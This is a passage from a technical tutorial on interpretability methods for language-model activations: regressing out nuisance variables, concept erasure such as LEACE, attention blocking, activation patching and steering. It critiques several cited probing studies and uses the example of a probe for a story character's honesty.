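Residualisation extends the subtraction to several nuisance variables, including numerical ones such as prompt length. A regression predicts each component of the activation from these variables, and the researcher keeps only the part it fails to predict. If the rows of $H$ are the activations and the columns of $C$ are the nuisance variables plus a column of ones, least squares gives

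$$\hat H=C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}H,\qquad R=H-\hat H.$$

In the data used for the fit, the residuals $R$ have zero correlation with every nuisance variable. If the only nuisance variable is the question, the prediction is the question's mean, and the method reduces to the subtraction above. The method removes only a straight-line relationship with length.

She should fit the regression on the training prompts and apply it unchanged to the test prompts. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*) predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy was too low, and in some scenarios significantly below chance. Fitting the regression within each fold removed this bias.

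With the original 200 prompts, accuracy can fall below chance if she subtracts each question's mean before splitting the data. The 100 honest vectors then add up to zero, so if the 80 in the training set average $m$, the 20 in the test set must average $-4m$. The same holds for the dishonest vectors. Any random difference between the training classes therefore reappears in the test set with the opposite sign and four times the size.

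Another option is to discard prompts until each question appears equally often in both classes, but Snoek and colleagues found that this inflated accuracy because it tended to remove cases that were hard to classify. With only two questions, a researcher can avoid this by discarding prompts at random within each combination of question and class. This removes most of the data when the question and the class are strongly correlated. If 90 of 100 honest scenarios have question A and 90 of 100 dishonest ones have question B, only 40 of the 200 prompts remain.

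### Why removal can't separate a question from a label that matches it

When each class has its own question, the regression predicts each class's mean exactly, so both classes have residuals that average zero. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from activations, proves that a linear classifier can then do no better than a constant output. For any convex loss $L$, such as that of logistic regression,

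$$\mathbb E\bigl[L(w\cdot h+b,\,y)\bigr]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_y\bigl[L(w\cdot\bar h_y+b,\,y)\bigr]=\mathbb E_y\bigl[L(w\cdot\bar h+b,\,y)\bigr].$$

The inequality holds because the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The equality holds because both class means $\bar h_y$ equal the overall mean $\bar h$. The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every prompt the same output.

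The proof doesn't depend on why the classes originally differed. In the two-cell dataset, the original difference of 6 could come from the question, honesty, or both, and the residuals would still have equal means. He, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that chance performance after erasure holds by construction on the fitted data.

Accuracy can still differ somewhat from chance, because it isn't a convex loss. Suppose three of four honest prompts score 1 and the fourth scores −3, while three of four dishonest prompts score −1 and the fourth scores 3. Both classes average zero, but a cut-off at zero labels 75% of the prompts correctly. A nonlinear classifier may also separate classes that have the same mean but scatter differently. The brain-imaging paper *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction* subtracted each condition's mean to test whether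 a classifier could separate the conditions by their scatter alone.

Removal becomes informative once the question and honesty vary separately, and partial overlap weakens it. Let $y$ be 1 for honest and −1 for dishonest, let $c$ be 1 for question A and −1 for question B, and suppose that in one direction the activation is $ay+bc$ plus noise. If $y$ and $c$ have correlation $\rho$, regression on $c$ estimates its coefficient as $b+a\rho$ and leaves $a(y-\rho c)$. The difference between the class averages is then

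$$2a(1-\rho^2).$$

The question's effect $b$ has gone, but so has part of the effect of honesty:

| Honest scenarios with A, and dishonest with B | Correlation $\rho$ | Honesty's effect that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 100% | 1 | 0% |

She can avoid this loss by including honesty in the regression on the training prompts and subtracting only the question's estimated effect. The estimates become less precise as the overlap grows, and at 100% overlap the regression can't separate $a$ from $b$.

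With partial overlap, she can also evaluate the classifier separately on prompts that share the same question. He et al. make this kind of comparison on chest X-rays, where drainage tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. They erased tube status from the image embeddings. A classifier given only the erased embeddings did worse at recovering tube status than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

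In the original two-cell dataset, no calculation on the activations at token 92 can separate the question's effect from the concept's. She can still use the activations at token 80, which precedes the question. Otherwise she has to run the 200 missing prompts.

### The residuals in Sahoo and colleagues' study

Sahoo and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). Each task's label was the benchmark it came from. The αNLI tasks had two answer options, and the others had four.

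Logistic regression on the last input token separated the three classes with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. The researchers then used ridge regression to remove the effects of source, option count and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because source and label are the same variable. Removing the source makes the three class means practically equal, so accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if Qwen had three distinct representations of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that removing the source may also remove genuine signal, but still call the separation "entirely format-driven".

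Their criticism of the original claim doesn't depend on residualisation. A classifier for the source dataset necessarily also scored 100%, because its labels were identical to those for deduction. The score is therefore no better evidence that the model represents deduction than that it recognises LogiQA. Format and subject matter could plausibly explain the score, but the study shows only that the data can't distinguish them from reasoning.

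Sahoo and colleagues suggest removing only option count and response length in future work, but this wouldn't settle the question either. LogiQA and ARC both have four options, and a classifier still separated them almost perfectly. The two datasets differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in the intended kind of reasoning. Response length is also a doubtful nuisance variable, because the model writes its response after the activation, and a real difference in reasoning could make some responses longer.

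Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, but this figure seems wrong. Only αNLI has two options, so the classifier can identify all 250 of its examples. The other two classes both have four options and 250 examples each, so always guessing one of them gets another 250 right. The total is 500 of 750, or 66.7%. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it follows from the class sizes.

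The researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The closest description matched the task's label in 42.5% of cases, which they interpret as evidence that the model's strategy is largely uniform. If all 750 responses were included, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so there is some relationship between the reasoning and the label. It could come from subject matter, since the comparison used the model's own activations for the texts.

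They also steered the model, which means adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. The vector was the difference between the mean activations of two kinds of reasoning. On tasks that the model had previously got wrong, steering produced the right answer in 40.0% of cases, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five random directions must have done at least as well as the real one, which gives

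$$p=\frac{5+1}{20+1}=0.286.$$

The test used at most 15 tasks, so the difference amounts to about one task. A test this small can't show that the direction has no effect. The comparison with random directions is necessary because 40% would have looked impressive without it.

### Why a classifier's direction is an unreliable guide to removal

Another way to remove a concept is to train a classifier for it and delete the classifier's direction from the activations. With a direction $u$ of length 1, the new activation is

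$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u.$$

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that such a classifier can use other features even when the concept alone would give 100% accuracy. The proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. If another feature also separates those examples, using it together with the concept gives a larger margin. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

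Suppose one component of the activation is 1 for honest and −1 for dishonest characters, and another is 5 for question A and −5 for question B. The original dataset contains only $(1,5)$ and $(-1,-5)$. A classifier that uses only honesty has a margin of 1. The classifier with the largest margin uses the direction $(1,5)$ and has a margin of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, so most of its weight is on the question.

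If the researcher deletes this direction, she removes most of the question's effect and hardly any of the honesty signal. An honest scenario with question B moves from $(1,-5)$ to about $(1.9,-0.4)$, while a dishonest one with question A ends at about $(-1.9,0.4)$. The deletion was meant to remove honesty, but it makes honesty easier to detect on these prompts.

Kumar and colleagues tested the consequences with a method that repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes its direction. They started with text classifiers trained not to use the concept, so removing it correctly should not have affected them. On an artificial dataset, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to 50%. They also used MultiNLI, a dataset of logical relations between sentences, where the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The same happened there whenever the concept correlated with the main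 label.

Stopping the removal at the first drop in accuracy didn't solve the problem. In the artificial dataset, when the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, the main classifier depended more on the concept at that point than before the removal. Changing the concept in the text changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results undermine amnesic probing, a method that deletes a concept and treats any loss of performance as evidence that the model used it. In the example, deleting the supposed honesty direction could prevent the model from distinguishing question A from question B. Its answers would then get worse even if it never used that direction to represent honesty.

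LEACE computes the direction from class means instead of training a classifier, and changes the activations as little as possible. But if honesty and the question always occur together, it still cannot remove one without the other.

### Three interventions and their predictions

Suppose the researcher has a classifier at token 92 that outputs "honest" or "dishonest". It may detect the question, or it may detect honesty, which the model may or may not use to answer. These explanations predict different results, none of them measured:

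| Intervention | Classifier detects the question | Detects honesty, and the model uses it | Detects honesty, but the model doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention from the question to the scenario | Accuracy on the original prompts stays near 100% | Accuracy falls to 50% | Accuracy falls to 50% |
| Swap an honest scenario's activations for a dishonest one's | Output stays the same | Output changes | Output changes |
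| Add the classifier's direction | The model may confuse the two questions | Its answer to A moves towards "yes", its answer to B doesn't | Neither answer moves more than with random directions |

Blocking and swapping show which part of the prompt the classifier depends on. Only either steering or a swap restricted to the classifier's direction can distinguish between the last two columns.

### Block attention from the question to the scenario

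The researcher changes the attention mask so that every token from 81 onwards gives zero weight to tokens 1 to 80:

$$M_{ij}=-\infty\qquad\text{for } i\ge 81 \text{ and } j\le 80.$$

If she does this in every layer, the activation at token 92 depends only on the question, not on which of the 200 scenarios is used. The trained classifier then gives one output for all the A prompts and one for all the B prompts, so it can score only 100%, 50% or 0% on the original prompts. A score of 100% shows that the question alone is enough to produce the original result, but not that honesty contributed nothing, since a classifier that uses both cues could also score 100%.

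As with the conflict prompts, she must use the classifier she has already trained. On the crossed prompts, any classifier scores exactly 50% after the block, so that result is only a check on the code.

The block also has to cover every later token. If she blocks only token 92, information about the scenario can still reach that token through tokens 81 to 91, which have already attended to the scenario. It can also reach the model's answer through the template tokens after the question.

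The vector at token 92 may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, as it may be when she runs the question without a story. A drop to 50% is therefore weaker evidence than a score that stays at 100%.

Blocking only some layers can show at which layers the question's tokens collect information. If blocking layers 1 to 15 doesn't change the answer but blocking the later layers does, the model can answer using what it retrieves after layer 15. Blocking a single sentence is harder to interpret. If the character tells a lie in tokens 60 to 70, tokens 71 to 80 may already contain information about it, so an unchanged answer wouldn't show that the lie was irrelevant.

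### Swap the scenario's activations

In a swap, also called activation patching, the researcher runs two prompts and copies activations from one into the other. For example, she might use an honest and a dishonest scenario, each 80 tokens long and followed by question A. At a chosen layer, she replaces the honest scenario's activations with the dishonest scenario's and lets the model continue.

Swapping the scenario tokens' activations between two prompts with the same scenario but different questions is an exact control. The causal mask prevents the later question from affecting these activations, so the swap must leave the answer unchanged apart from rounding. If the answer changes noticeably, the code has copied activations from the wrong tokens.

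To measure the effect of a real swap, she can use the recovery score from *Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission on moral judgements:

$$R=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{original}}{\text{donor}-\text{original}}.$$

Each term is the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". As an invented example, suppose this preference is 4 for the honest scenario, −2 for the dishonest one and −1 after the swap. Then $R=(-1-4)/(-2-4)=0.83$, so the swap transfers 83% of the difference between the two scenarios.

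If she swaps all 80 tokens before the first layer, $R$ is 1 by construction, because the model then processes exactly the dishonest prompt. If she swaps them after the last layer, $R$ is 0 by construction, because the swap can no longer affect the answer at token 92. In the layers where $R$ falls between these extremes, the information needed for the answer moves from the scenario's tokens to the question's tokens.

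A full swap transfers the whole story, including its plot and vocabulary. A change in the answer therefore doesn't show that the model represents honesty. She can use pairs of stories that differ only in whether the character lies, or swap only the component along the classifier's direction. For an honest activation $h_H$ and a dishonest one $h_D$, the restricted swap is

$$h'=h_H+\bigl[(h_D-h_H)\cdot u\bigr]u.$$

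If the answer changes, the model's later layers respond to that component. But the change may still be due to topic if $u$ partly represents topic.

Swapping the vector at token 92 tests something different, because that vector contains information about the scenario, the question and the upcoming answer. Copying it after the last layer always reproduces the donor's answer.

### Steer along the classifier's direction

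To steer, the researcher adds the classifier's direction to the activation at token 92,

$$h'=h+\lambda u,$$

and measures the change in the model's preference for "Yes". A natural choice for $\lambda$ is the distance between the two class averages along $u$, since much larger values can make the output incoherent. She should test both questions:

- If $u$ encodes honesty and the model uses it, the answer to "Is this person being honest?" should move towards "Yes", and the answer to "Is this person at work?" should stay about the same.
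- If $u$ encodes a general "yes", both answers should move towards "Yes".
- If $u$ encodes question A, adding it after question B may make the model answer as if it had received question A. For an honest character on holiday, the answer would move from "No" to "Yes". For a dishonest character at work, it would move from "Yes" to "No".

Testing only question A on dishonest characters could not distinguish the first two cases.

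She needs random directions of the same length as controls, because any large enough change can affect the answer. If $k$ of $N$ random directions have at least as large an effect as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random directions and 0.005 with 199.

Having a larger effect than random directions is still weak evidence that a direction encodes the concept. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so steering with it barely changes the features that the model uses. A direction that encodes the question's wording could easily have a larger effect, as in Shi's study of moral questions. She should therefore also steer with directions from real but irrelevant differences, such as indoor versus outdoor stories, and with the difference between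 the two questions.

A successful result shows that adding the direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test whether it does, she can remove the component along $u$ and check whether the answers to question A stop depending on honesty while those to question B remain correct. If nothing changes, the same information may also be present in other directions, or later layers may retrieve it from the scenario again.

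### A label that is readable but not used

*Decoded but Unused* gives an example of information that a classifier can read but that has no measurable effect on the model's answer. The study used 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each had a sympathetic, a condemning and a neutral version, followed by a question about whether the actions were justified. The study compared Gemma-3-4B before and after training to follow instructions.

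Logistic regressions on the final token separated sympathetic from condemning versions, with all versions of a dilemma held out together. The shift is the average difference that the sympathetic version made to the preference for "Yes" over "No":

| Model | Classifier accuracy | Shift towards "Yes" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 92.0% | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| After instruction training | 96.5% | 12.18 | 9.48 to 14.82 |

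The classifiers were almost equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy alone would not have revealed that only the trained model's verdict depended on the framing.

Interventions on the trained model support the claim that it uses this information. At layer 20 of 34, copying the final token's activation from the condemning version into the sympathetic one transferred 89% of the difference in verdict, and the reverse swap transferred 52%. These figures cover the 83 dilemmas where the original difference was large enough to give a stable ratio.

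In the same study, deleting the four directions along which the two framings differed most reduced the shift at layer 25 by 99%, while deleting the most effective of 20 random sets of four reduced it by 5%. The four directions came from the same dilemmas they were tested on, so deleting them might have less effect on new ones. In a separate test, disabling ten selected attention heads lowered the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while with ten random heads disabled it was about 12.4.

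The classifiers may have detected little more than wording. The framing is a property of how the text is written, and accuracy was at least 85% at every layer of both models, as one would expect if the vocabulary were enough to identify the framing. A text-only baseline would help test this. The interventions show that something in the framing affects the verdict, but they can't establish that it is an abstract representation of sympathy.

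"Unused" also applies only to the output that the study measured. A model without instruction training may not treat the prompt as a question to answer, in which case the dilemma might not affect whether it favors "Yes" or "No". The model could still use the sympathetic tone to predict the next sentence of the story. The same limit applies to honesty. If steering doesn't change the answer to question A, the researcher should also check whether it changes how the model continues the character's story.
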